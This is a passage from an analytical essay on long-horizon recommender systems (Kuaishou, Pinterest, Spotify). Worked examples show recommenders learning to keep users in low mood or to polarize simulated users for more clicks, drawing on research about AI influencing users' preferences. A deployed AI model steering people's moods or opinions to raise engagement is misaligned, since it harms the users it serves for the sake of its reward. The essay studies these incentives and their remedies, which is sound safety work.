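Other companies and teams have trained for some form of return, though not all with reinforcement learning. AURO uses reinforcement learning, and so does RLIV-UA, the method in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins, instead uses supervised learning, which trains a model to predict outcomes from labelled past examples. The model in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a user will come back to a saved Pin, and the one in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, by a second Pinterest team, predicts several kinds of later behaviour. Spotify's podcast recommender, described in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations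 for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024), uses reinforcement learning to make a single improvement to an existing policy.

| System | Method | What earns reward | How far ahead it looks | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLIV-UA (Li and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Clicks, views, follows and gifts between a user and one author | Discount of 0.9 per interaction with that author | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
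| AURO (Xue and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | A short returning time | Discount of 0.9 per step | Seven-day return rate +0.014% over RLUR |
| Pinterest revisits (Jiang and colleagues) | Supervised prediction | Saving a Pin and going back to it | Up to six days after the save | Active users +0.10% |
| Pinterest downstream rewards (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization*) | Supervised prediction | Later saves and downloads, interest in new topics; quick exits count against | Mostly the rest of the session | Weekly active users +0.1% for one of the rewards |
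| Spotify podcasts (Maystre and colleagues) | One step of reinforcement learning | Days on which the user listens to the recommended show | Months | Listening from recommendations +81% over 60 days |

These results can't be used to rank the systems because they have different baselines and measure different things. Spotify's 81%, for example, covers only listening that came from the recommendations in question, among users affected by those recommendations.

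RLIV-UA treats each user-author pair as a relationship with its own history. Its effective horizon is ten interactions with that author, which could take an evening with a favourite or many months with someone the user rarely sees. The discount does not depend on the time between interactions, so unlike RLUR's objective, this one gives no extra reward for an earlier return. If low mood affected this objective, it would be through attachment to particular authors. The reward is the same whether a user watches a streamer every night because she is miserable or because the streamer cheers her up.

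Learning about such relationships is difficult even with Kuaishou's data, because the company can't store a record for every pair, and Li and colleagues could match an interaction with the previous one only 47% of the time. So they train a model to predict what the relationship will look like at the next interaction, and the system learns from these predictions instead of the real sequence.

In a simulator, a ranking model optimised for clicks had the highest click rate, 0.59, but its sessions lasted only about two requests. RLIV-UA, which has a longer horizon, had a click rate of 0.50 and sessions of almost thirteen requests. At least for simulated users, optimising over a longer horizon can therefore favour quite different videos from those ranked highest for immediate clicks.

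Li and colleagues tested the system on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, with 20% of users in the treatment group. The table shows the gains. An earlier test on live streams at Kwai raised revenue by 38.64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. The size of that gain is doubtful because the interval is wide and isn't centred on the estimate, although the stated method should centre it there.

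**AURO**, which Xue and colleagues designed for changing conditions, learns from returning time alone, without a second critic for watch time. On the unnamed short-video platform they studied, users' average chance of returning the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. Such swings are hundreds of times larger than the effects these systems aim for, so only a randomized comparison can separate a system's effect from them.

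AURO's main addition is a part of the network that gives similar codes to situations in which it expects similar long-term reward, which bears on the fourth condition. If people in low mood came back unusually soon, the system could learn to group their situations and treat them alike. It would also group these situations with those of users who return quickly for happier reasons, and a policy that depended only on the code could not distinguish the two. Xue and colleagues show that situations with similar expected reward cluster, but do not examine what the people in each cluster have in common.

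In a two-week live test with an average of 25 million active users a day, AURO raised the seven-day return rate by 0.014% over RLUR and time in the app by 0.026%. Comments rose by 0.84%. In the same test, a standard algorithm called TD3 reduced time in the app by 0.069% without a clear change in the return rate. The two measures can therefore change separately, and an incentive created by rewarding one may not arise from rewarding the other.

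Xue and colleagues also ran a test with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, which has no data on returns to an app. They assumed that satisfied users come back sooner, so they assigned larger retention rewards to films with higher ratings. The test may be useful for comparing algorithms, but it can't show whether people return to things they don't value, because the assumption rules that out.

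### Pinterest's predictions of later behaviour

Jiang and colleagues chose a fairly specific sign of retention, a user returning to a Pin she has saved. Their label is positive if she sees the saved Pin in her own profile on the same day, or opens it there within six days. They added a prediction of this label to the ranking formula, with a weight 1.27 times that of an ordinary save.

The test ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. The number of active users rose by 0.10%, total time on Pinterest by 0.39%, and the number of sessions longer than five minutes by 0.41%. People who went back to a Pin quickly were also active on more days in the following month, but Jiang and colleagues point out that active users may simply return sooner to everything. The randomized test is therefore better evidence that the new ranking brings people back.

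The change at Pinterest also shifted what people saved. Saves rose most for topics with a high predicted chance of a save and a later revisit, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and tended to fall for topics with a low one, such as finance, health and quotations. A retention signal can thus change the mix of content without anyone intending it, and the same could happen with content that affects mood. But this signal requires users to deliberately save something and return to it, so it does little to reward numb scrolling.

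The downstream-rewards team started with a wider search for early signs of retention. They studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded a rise to three or more active days a week. About 4% of these users did so. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Light browsing across many topics also looked like a good sign, but was a bad one after the team controlled for how much each person had seen.

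This counts somewhat against the idea that passive use leads to lasting retention. However, the users in the study were barely active to begin with, so they did not include people who already scroll every night when they feel low.

The same team found that longer sessions preceded quicker returns at every cutoff they tried, from 2 to 38 minutes. After sessions longer than five minutes, the median user came back about 2.2 hours sooner than after shorter ones. The data are observational, so much of the pattern could arise because heavy users have both long sessions and short gaps between them. The finding doesn't show that lengthening a person's session would bring her back sooner, and it is even weaker evidence about sessions that run long because the user feels miserable.

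In one of the live tests, Pinterest added a penalty for Pins that users open and leave within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement worsened among less active users. Pinterest cut the threshold to half a second for those users and kept it at one second for the most active ones, and the trends in daily and weekly active users were then positive for both groups. Pinterest found the problem because it compared users by activity level. To find a similar problem among users in low mood, a company would need some measure of mood to group users by.

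### How Spotify values a recommendation

Maystre and colleagues start from the idea that good recommendations lead to listening habits, such as following a podcast for months. For each user and show they predict "stickiness", the expected number of future days on which the user will listen to it. The value of recommending a show is then

(chance of listening if recommended − chance if not) × (1 + gain in later listening days from one listen)

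with a small discount on the later days. Suppose a recommendation raises the chance that someone tries show A by 10 percentage points, and a first listen leads to two further days of listening on average. A is worth 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. Show B gains only 5 points, but a first listen leads to nine further days, so B is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 and goes first. The earlier system picked whichever show the user was most likely to try.

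This reward leaves much less room for an incentive based on mood. It counts days, not minutes, so a five-hour binge on a bad night counts the same as a ten-minute episode. It also credits a recommendation only with later listening to the same show. If a bleak podcast left someone low and she then played more music or other podcasts, the bleak show would get no credit for that listening. The remaining risk is a show that itself keeps listeners low and coming back, which stickiness would reward like any other listening habit.

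Spotify adopted this narrow form of credit because the effect of one recommendation on months of app use is hard to estimate. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifelong health. In their offline experiments, the narrower model needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic approach. Any recommender that had to discover a slow effect of mood on total use by itself would face the same difficulty. RLUR reduces the difficulty differently, by adjusting eight weights at every request instead of valuing single items, so Spotify's figure doesn't directly apply to it.

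### Users who never come back

Returning time is undefined for a user who leaves for good, so an objective based on it does not handle churn well. In RLUR, the reward for a session arrives only when the next session starts. Cai and colleagues do not say how they score a user's last session, and the choice can change what the policy learns.

Take a user who always returns exactly when predicted, so that each gap costs 1 and the discounted total is 20. Here is what her permanent departure after the current session would cost under four possible rules:

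- If the system drops sessions without a return from its data, the departure costs nothing, because the learner never sees it.
- If it records one capped gap and ends the sequence, the cost is 3. On this measure, losing her looks much better than keeping her at 20, although the second critic would register the loss of her future watch time.
- If it records one capped gap and then assumes that she carries on as before, the cost is 3 + 0.95 × 20 = 22, barely more than if she had stayed.
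- If it charges the cap for every session that she would have had, the cost is 3 × 20 = 60.

Only the last of these penalises churn heavily. The first is easy to adopt by accident, because a training example is incomplete until the user's next session. It would also bias the system towards rankings that bring some users back sooner but drive others away. If a change made 95 users in 100 return 10% sooner and the other five leave for good, the training data would include only the 95, and the change would look like an improvement. Low mood might well have this kind of mixed effect, drawing some people back to the app and making others give it up.

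The simulators don't help here. In the one Cai and colleagues built, every user returns within ten days. Xue and colleagues assume that the number of days until a return follows a geometric distribution, so everyone comes back eventually. Maystre and colleagues include permanent departure, but as a fixed chance that doesn't depend on the recommendations, so their policy can't earn more reward by keeping users or lose any by driving them away. Pinterest's revisit label avoids the problem by using a fixed window, so a user who never returns counts the same as one who returns after the window ends.

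RLUR's live test does count the people who leave, because each departure lowers the group's number of daily active users. That number rose by 0.2%, so whatever scoring rule the team used, RLUR gained at least as much activity elsewhere as it lost through departures. The published averages could still hide a smaller group that left, because Cai and colleagues do not break down the live results, even between highly active and less active users, for whom they trained separate policies.

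## Formal analysis of when a longer horizon rewards low mood

Low mood might lengthen a user's visits and also make her more likely to quit the app. Which effect matters more in a long-horizon objective depends on the discount factor and on how many users leave. An invented example with two moods and two feeds can be solved by hand.

### A user with two moods

At the start of each session a user is in either a neutral or a low mood, and the system shows her either a steady feed or a gloomy one. The feed determines the chance that she returns for another session and her mood when she does. A user who doesn't return has left for good.

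| | Steady feed | Gloomy feed |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched by a neutral user | 30 | 27 |
| Minutes watched by a low user | 36 | 40 |
| Mood at the start of the next session | Neutral | Low |
| Chance of returning | 0.99 | p |

The numbers are based on the assumption that users in low mood watch more than neutral users on either feed. A neutral user is also assumed to like the gloomy feed slightly less than the other one, so putting her in low mood reduces watch time by three minutes at first.

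Myopic ranking compares only the minutes in the current session. It gives a neutral user the steady feed, because she spends 30 minutes on it rather than 27, and she stays neutral. It gives a low user the gloomy feed, because she spends 40 minutes on it rather than 36, and she starts the next session low again. In this example, myopic ranking therefore keeps low users from recovering, though it doesn't make anyone low.

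Now take a discount factor of 0.95 per session, as in RLUR. If a neutral user always gets the steady feed, each session counts for 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 of the one before, because she has a 99% chance of returning. The total is

30 × (1 + 0.9405 + 0.9405² + …) = 30 / (1 − 0.9405) = 504.2 minutes.

If she always gets the gloomy feed, the first session brings 27 minutes and every later one 40. With p at 0.98, each session counts for 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 of the one before, and the total is

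27 + 0.931 × 40 / (1 − 0.931) = 566.7 minutes.

The long-horizon policy therefore lowers her mood, losing three minutes tonight, and then keeps it low. It also keeps a user's mood low if it is already low, because gloomy feeds then bring 579.7 minutes and steady feeds bring 510.2.

When p is 0.95, both decisions reverse. Gloomy feeds now yield 397.3 minutes from a neutral user, while steady feeds yield 504.2, so the policy leaves her mood neutral. From a user in low mood, gloomy feeds yield 410.3 minutes and steady feeds yield 510.2, so the policy lifts her mood, which myopic ranking never does.

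The break-even value of p for putting a neutral user in a low mood is about 0.971. The steady feed loses 1% of users per session, so low mood is rewarded as long as the gloomy feed loses less than about 2.9%. The break-even value for keeping a user in a low mood is almost the same, about 0.970.

The result also depends on what else the system can show. Suppose a third feed puts a neutral user in a good mood. She watches it for 27 minutes in the first session and 38 minutes in each later one, and she returns after each session with probability 0.99. That feed is worth 627.7 minutes, compared with 566.7 from making her low, and it would still be worth more if her good-mood sessions lasted anything over about 34 minutes. Low mood is the best strategy only if it holds users' attention better than every other mood the system can produce, after accounting for users who leave.

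The fourth condition, that the learner can find and apply the strategy, is unusually easy to meet in this example because the long-horizon policy shows everyone the same feed and doesn't need to detect mood. If some people watched more when their mood was low and others closed the app, the policy would need some information to tell the two groups apart.

### When the reward is a quick return

Suppose the system is instead trained to minimize returning time. For simplicity, assume that every user eventually comes back, 8 hours after a steady feed and g hours after a gloomy one. At a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted sum of returning times is 160 hours for the steady feed, as in the RLUR example, and 20g hours for the gloomy one. The gloomy feed is therefore better by this measure if g is 6 (120 hours) but worse if g is 10 (200 hours).

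The calculation no longer includes the minutes watched, so only the effect of mood on return matters. The discount factor also cancels, because it multiplies both totals equally. If the next gap always depends on the latest feed in this way, the break-even is 8 hours even for a system whose horizon ends at the next return.

If a gloomy feed lengthens a user's later sessions but delays her return from 8 hours to 10, a system that rewards minutes of use may keep her mood low, while one that rewards quicker returns may lift it. Evidence that sad people scroll for longer therefore supports an incentive to keep users in low mood only in the system that rewards minutes. Permanent departures would matter if the system penalized them heavily, but RLUR's cap on each gap between sessions makes a heavy penalty less likely.

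### What a longer horizon changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study such problems in general. In their model a person has a cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. Under what they call real-time reward, the system maximizes a sum in which the user's state at each moment determines the reward for that moment:

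R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

where a is the action and the formula leaves out the rest of the situation for brevity. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximize this sum, because clicks and minutes reflect how the user feels at the time. The two-mood example has the same form, with mood as θ and minutes as the reward.

Some earlier papers recommended keeping systems myopic to avoid giving them an incentive to influence people, while others described harms that occur with a horizon of a single step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

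A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system cannot carry out a ten-step strategy, even by accident, if its training episodes end after five steps. In the example, one session is enough to change a user's mood, so the strategy of lowering mood becomes available as soon as the system counts the next session.

A longer horizon also gives the system time to make up the reward it loses when it starts influencing a user. In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but comes to love them if the system shows him some. The first showing gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, while leaving him alone gives 10 a step. After two steps, the total reward is 0 for influencing him and 20 for leaving him alone, but after three steps the totals are 100 and 30. The three minutes lost on a neutral user's first gloomy feed are a similar but much smaller initial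 loss.

Finally, a longer horizon gives more weight to delayed losses, which in the two-mood example come from users leaving. A user who always gets steady feeds lasts 100 sessions on average, while one who always gets gloomy feeds lasts 50 if p is 0.98. With a discount factor of 0.95, most of the lost sessions come too late to count for much. At 0.99 they count for more, and the steady feed yields 1,507.5 discounted minutes, compared with 1,329.3 for the gloomy feed.

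With p at 0.98, putting a neutral user in a low mood is worthwhile only if the discount factor is between about 0.24 and 0.98. Below that range, the three minutes lost tonight outweigh the gain, and above it, the departures outweigh the gain. The incentive therefore appears and then disappears as the horizon grows. Carroll, Foote and colleagues construct a case with the same pattern, in which influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five, worthwhile from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile from sixteen on. In another of their cases, which is deliberately contrived, the best policy switches every time the horizon grows by one step. So a longer horizon doesn't consistently make a recommender safer or more dangerous.

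### The theorem and its assumptions

Their first theorem gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always rewards influence. A person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the original one, θ₀. Some action that the system can reach moves her to the changed state, θ₁, and she can never go back. There are finitely many situations and actions, and chance plays no part. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run. The theorem requires a policy π for which

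r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where s₀ is the starting situation, s′ is the situation just after the change, ε (epsilon) is some positive number, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never make the change. If this holds, then beyond some horizon every policy with the highest total real-time reward makes the change.

In the proof, the influencing policy may lose some reward while reaching the changed state, but only once. After that, it earns on average at least ε more reward per step than each competing policy, so over enough steps its gain exceeds the initial loss. Because there are only finitely many competing policies, a single horizon is long enough for it to outperform all of them.

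If no user ever left, the two-mood example would nearly meet the condition. In the long run, users would average 40 minutes a session with gloomy feeds and 30 with steady ones, an advantage of 10 minutes. The drop in mood isn't permanent, because a steady feed reverses it, but the argument still holds as long as the system can keep a user low by continuing the gloomy feed.

Moods also improve for reasons a feed doesn't control, which weakens the incentive to keep users low. Suppose a user who gets only gloomy feeds starts a fraction q of her sessions low and the rest neutral. She watches 27 + 13q minutes on average, which exceeds the steady feed's 30 only if q is above 3/13, or about 23%. If a night's sleep usually restores her mood, gloomy feeds don't increase her watch time over the steady feed, even when no users leave.

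User departure is a more important limitation, because if every user eventually leaves, the average reward over an infinite horizon is zero whatever the feed shows. The theorem's condition then fails, so the theorem implies nothing about this case. The theorem also sums rewards without discounting. With a fixed discount factor of 0.95, a system's effective horizon may never be long enough for influencing users to increase its total reward.

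The theorem doesn't determine whether the influence is harmful either. If a good mood raised use most, the same condition would give the system an incentive to cheer people up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make a related point with a second example, in which an AI trainer nudges Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She resents the nudges until she has energy, and then she wants more of them. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's example, but many people would approve of one outcome and object to the other. In the two-mood example, too, the judgement that "low" is worse than "neutral" is not part of the objective.

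### The case for a longer horizon

Clickbait is the clearest case in which a longer horizon removes a harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model a user who is either normal or disillusioned and a system that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more from a normal user now, but it leaves her disillusioned, and she then responds less to whatever she sees. A system that considers only the current step shows clickbait to every normal user, while one that plans two or more steps ahead and replans at each step shows news.

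If the system plans to a fixed end date instead of making a new plan at each step, the best policy shows news until the last step and then shows clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the end date and isn't counted. A company that scored users over a fixed 30 days could create the same incentive near the end of the period, if the system could tell how much time was left.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues cite a 2019 talk by Chen, lead author of YouTube's REINFORCE paper, as evidence that a longer horizon worked against clickbait on the platform. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) reports a similar result with simulated users. Novel items earn a high reward that fades with repetition, while each item's reward drifts towards its inherent value to the user. The method that accounts for these changes does worse than the other methods tested over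 short horizons and much better over long ones.

Both results depend on the assumption that use eventually reflects what people value. Disillusioned users respond less, so the reward for an overrated item falls. If miserable users drifted away, as they do in the two-mood example with p at 0.95, a longer horizon would penalize low mood as it does clickbait. If low mood kept users watching for years without driving them away, even a very long horizon would not penalize it, because the harm to users would never reduce the platform's reward.

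A longer horizon can reduce one kind of influence while increasing another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which gives the system enough time to learn how to form addictive habits in users. They consider it an open empirical question whether current systems learn harmful strategies of that kind.

### How retraining can lengthen a short horizon

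A recommender with a discount factor of zero isn't necessarily myopic. Suppose a platform trains a model to predict a long-term metric, such as a user's total viewing over the coming months, for each item it might show now. The system picks the item with the highest prediction. It does no planning, and its developers may not think of it as reinforcement learning. But the platform deploys it, records what happens, retrains the prediction model on the new data, and repeats the process.

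Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that this loop has the same form as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Policy iteration repeats the one-step improvement in SlateQ's live test, each time valuing actions as if the current policy made all later choices. With accurate estimates, repeated rounds lead to the best long-horizon policy. They say they had found no published version of this argument, though some practitioners already knew it informally. They conclude that the effective horizon of a repeatedly retrained recommender may be best thought of as the longest horizon in the metrics it predicts.

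The two-mood example shows how this could happen. Let p be 0.98 and the metric be discounted minutes from the current session onwards. The platform starts by showing everyone the steady feed, except for a few gloomy feeds it shows at random to learn their effect. The table gives the predictions at each round of retraining.

| Round | Neutral user: steady, gloomy | Low user: steady, gloomy | Policy after retraining |
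|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 504.2, 502.0 | 510.2, 515.0 | Gloomy feed for low users only |
| 2 | 504.2, 566.7 | 510.2, 579.7 | Gloomy feed for everyone |
| 3 | 563.0, 566.7 | 569.0, 579.7 | No further change |

In round 1, making a neutral user low doesn't increase total reward, because the existing system would show her a steady feed next time and she would recover. Once the system keeps low users low, making a neutral user low does increase total reward, so the system starts doing it in round 2. This two-stage strategy emerges without anyone designing it or any part of the software looking ahead. With p at 0.95, the same process benefits users, because a platform that starts with myopic ranking learns in one round to lift low users' mood.

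Maystre and colleagues describe the same dependence at Spotify. Recommending a podcast for the first time might be valuable only if the system is likely to recommend it again later. They made one such improvement to an existing policy, and *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes another. That method ranks items by a weighted average of the existing recommender's score and the estimated number of later conversions, such as purchases, if the existing policy continues. In its analysis, expected conversions from every user state are then at least as high as before. Further rounds would build on that result, but one round is far from the full optimum.

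### How far the retraining argument holds

The argument depends on several conditions that real platforms only partly meet, beginning with a suitable metric. Retraining can approach the long-horizon optimum only if the metric includes all later outcomes and discounts them consistently. Companies often use a fixed window instead, which can produce a different policy. Suppose p is 0.95, the platform starts by giving everyone steady feeds, and the metric is total minutes in this session and the next, undiscounted. For a neutral user, a steady feed scores 30 + 0.99 × 30 = 59.7 and a gloomy one scores 27 + 0.95 × 36 = 61.2. The platform would learn to make neutral users low, although the long-horizon policy at a discount factor of 0.95 leaves them neutral.

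The data must also include the actions in question, and a system that always shows the item with the highest prediction never shows the alternatives. Showing some items at random solves this for single items, but sustained patterns of recommendations remain rare in the data.

Noise is probably the biggest obstacle. In round 1, the gloomy feed brings 4.8 more minutes from a low user than the steady feed does. If total discounted viewing varied between users with a standard deviation of 300 minutes, a randomized test would need about 62,500 low users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a large platform, but the 4.8 minutes are the effect of a whole session's feed. If fifty videos each contributed a fiftieth of it, a test of one video would need about 156 million users in each group. Prediction models do better than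 separate tests because they combine data across similar videos, but only if the similarities they use are related to mood.

Maystre and colleagues found this problem severe in practice. Spotify often could not distinguish the effects of even large, lasting changes to recommendations from ordinary variation in behaviour, despite testing them on many users. Separate teams also ran the home page, search and playlists, and each optimized for immediate results, so no single team controlled all the systems that affected a user's later experience.

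The process is also slow, because a platform that waits 60 days for each outcome can complete only about six rounds a year. Its catalogue and users change in the meantime. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties, and also that platforms filter and re-rank items after making predictions.

These obstacles make it unlikely that ordinary retraining brings a recommender close to the true long-horizon optimum. It may not need to get that close to cause harm, since two rounds were enough in the example. A company therefore cannot show that its system is myopic just by pointing to the discount factor. It would also have to disclose what the predictions measure, over what period, and how it uses the results to retrain. Experiments with simulated users have found that other features of training can also expose incentives that a zero discount factor appeared to rule out.

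### Shortening the horizon

The simplest proposed remedy is to reduce the discount factor or train on shorter sequences. This works against strategies that need many steps, or that lose reward at first and take a long time to make up for it. It can also remove from the objective the later losses that had kept the system from adopting a harmful strategy.

In the two-mood example with p at 0.95, a system with a discount factor of 0.95 shows neutral users steady feeds. Suppose its designers, worried about manipulation, cut the factor to 0.8, which shortens the effective horizon from twenty sessions to five. Gloomy feeds then yield 153.7 minutes from a neutral user and steady feeds yield 144.2, so the system starts showing neutral users gloomy feeds, which the designers were trying to prevent. Shortening the horizon would protect neutral users only if the discount factor fell below about 0.28.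 Even then, low users would be worse off, because myopic ranking keeps them low.

A shorter horizon also gives up the benefits of planning, such as avoiding clickbait, and engineers have commercial reasons to restore them by other means. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method that plans only to the end of a session. Because recommendations affect which sessions people start, it adds a bonus at that point for the user's expected later behaviour, such as the number of sessions per month. If users in low mood start more sessions, and the system can link this to what it showed them, the bonus restores the incentive to keep their mood low, which the short horizon had removed.

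### Ignoring effects that pass through mood

Another approach keeps the long horizon but does not reward the system for usage it gains by changing the user's mood. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for any "delicate" part of a situation, meaning a part that deliberate action can easily damage and for which a good reward is hard to write down.

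The method starts with a graph of causes and effects. In a feed, one path runs from the recommendation directly to viewing, and another runs from the recommendation through mood to later viewing. The designer cuts the link from recommendation to mood. The training procedure then scores each action by the reward it would have produced if the user's mood had developed as it would under some default, with the action's other effects unchanged. The system can still respond to mood when it chooses what to show, but it can't increase its reward by changing the user's mood.

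Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent hurrying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects a reward of 10, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. The second agent won't push the person in, but it will take advantage of an accidental fall by using the short path.

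The same thing happens in the two-mood example. Let the default be the steady feed, so that training assumes everyone's next session starts neutral. A neutral user gets the steady feed, as she should. For a low user, the gloomy feed scores 40 + 474.2 = 514.2 and the steady feed scores 36 + 474.2 = 510.2, so the system shows her the gloomy feed. In reality, her next session starts low, and so does the one after that. With p at 0.95, this is worse for her than the ordinary long-horizon objective, under which the system lifts her mood to keep her from leaving. A path-specific objective removes the reward for improving a user's mood as well as the reward for lowering it.

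That result assumes that gloomy feeds drive people away by lowering their mood. If the designer's graph instead treats departure as a direct effect of the feed, the gloomy feed scores only 495.0 and the low user gets the steady feed. The protection therefore depends on a causal question that a platform may not be able to answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone are not enough, in general, to work out effects of this kind over more than one step. Doing so also requires extra assumptions or a simulator, and at least partial observation of the delicate state, which they admit is hard for psychological states.

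Removing the incentive also leaves side effects in place. In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues found that their objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method protects users only if a system that has no incentive to change them does them little harm. That may be a poor assumption for mood, since a feed could depress someone by showing her the upsetting stories it accurately predicts she will read.

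### Comparing with no recommender

Other proposals limit how far a system may change people compared with what would have happened without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if her cognitive state develops differently from how it would if the system always took no action. One objective they consider maximizes real-time reward subject to having no such influence.

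The loss from this constraint depends on how moods develop without the app. If a low mood would lift by the next session, the constraint forces the system to use the steady feed, and with p at 0.98 the platform loses 11% of the discounted minutes it could have had from a neutral user. If low moods persist when people are left alone, the constraint requires the system to keep low users low. With p at 0.95, it would have to show them gloomy feeds that yield 410.3 minutes instead of steady feeds that yield 510.2, which is bad for both the user and the company.

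Using the user's starting point as the baseline has a similar drawback. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* describes an algorithm that keeps a user's preferences close to where they began, provided that those preferences are known and the set of items is varied enough. This is a reasonable protection for political opinions, but if a user opens the app in a low mood, it would preserve that mood. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues criticizes such baselines because people also change without being manipulated, and many of those changes are good for them.

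It is also unclear what taking no action means for a feed that has to show something. It could mean a chronological feed, a list of the most popular posts, or no app at all, and each might affect mood differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat showing news as the default in their clickbait example, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* instead estimates how a user's preferences would have shifted naturally, but this requires a model of people whom the recommender has not already influenced.

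Carroll, Foote and colleagues also propose allowing a system to influence a user if every version of the user it could produce would rate the policy at least as highly as no action. This permits some beneficial changes, but a policy fails if even one version rates it lower. In the examples of Bob and Diana, only taking no action passes the test.

For mood, a one-sided constraint may be more practical. It would let the system raise users' moods but not leave them lower than the baseline would. Someone would have to decide that low mood is worse than neutral mood. That judgment is easier to defend than a ranking of political views, although people sometimes choose sad songs for good reasons. The constraint also requires a way to measure mood.

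## Simulations of recommenders that learn to change their users

The fourth condition depends partly on whether a standard learning algorithm can find the best-scoring policy from clicks and minutes alone, and researchers have mostly tested this on simulated users. A simulated user is a short program with a hidden state, such as a political leaning, and rules for how that state affects clicks and how recommendations affect the state. The learning algorithm receives only the clicks. If it learns to change the hidden state to get more reward, that kind of algorithm can find the strategy when the strategy increases reward. But the strategy increases reward in the simulation because of rules the researchers wrote, so the simulation can't show that it would do so with real people.

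### Users who click more once polarized

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* simulates a recommender that makes thirty recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source each time. The five users range from "strong left" to "strong right", and each has a separate probability of clicking on each source. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. A click earns the recommender a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones.

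The simulation also has a polarization rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that chance at 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarized, and they call the rule greatly simplified.

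The recommender used basic Q-learning, which keeps a separate value for every combination of state and action. Its only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. With the two left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it repeated the strategy on users it had not been trained on. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, on whom the rule has no effect.

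How many clicks the recommender gains by polarizing a user depends on the size of the polarizing effect. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average from the strong-left user. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would bring only 0.7 clicks but would raise her chance of clicking a left-wing article to the 75% ceiling. The remaining 23 left-wing articles would then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. If the factor were 1.02, starting with a right-wing article would lose 0.3 clicks and later gain only about 0.23, so the best policy would not change her opinions.

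The study has no myopic learner for comparison. A myopic learner that knew the click probabilities would always show the strong-left user left-wing articles, since a 40% chance of a click is better than a 10% chance. The researchers compared Q-learning with random recommendations and with a simple rule that recommends at random for ten rounds and then sticks to the source with the best click rate. The simple rule earned about as much reward as Q-learning, although its random phase would also have polarized users a little by accident. The extra reward from deliberate tampering was therefore probably small, yet the learner settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it.

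The simulation used basic Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, unlike the deep-learning versions that platforms would need. The result is therefore good evidence that tampering was the best policy in this small simulation, but weaker evidence that an industrial system would learn to tamper.

The paper also proposes a test for whether a system exploits tampering. To meet it, the system's policy must differ from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' opinions. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulator by switching off the polarization rule and retraining. The same comparison would work for mood, but only in a simulator, because a company can't switch off a feed's effect on its users' moods.

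### Users who become easier to predict

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* compares a long-horizon learner with a myopic one. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users are more likely to choose items that match their current preference. Their preferences then drift according to a rule from economics, in which people move towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while still giving some weight to what they like now.

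The researchers also assumed that users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees. This lets a recommender get more engagement from users with those preferences, which gives it an incentive to make users predictable.

The table gives the average total score over 1,000 simulated users. The second row gives the score for the same choices under the user's initial preferences, and the third under the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The researchers use random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender.

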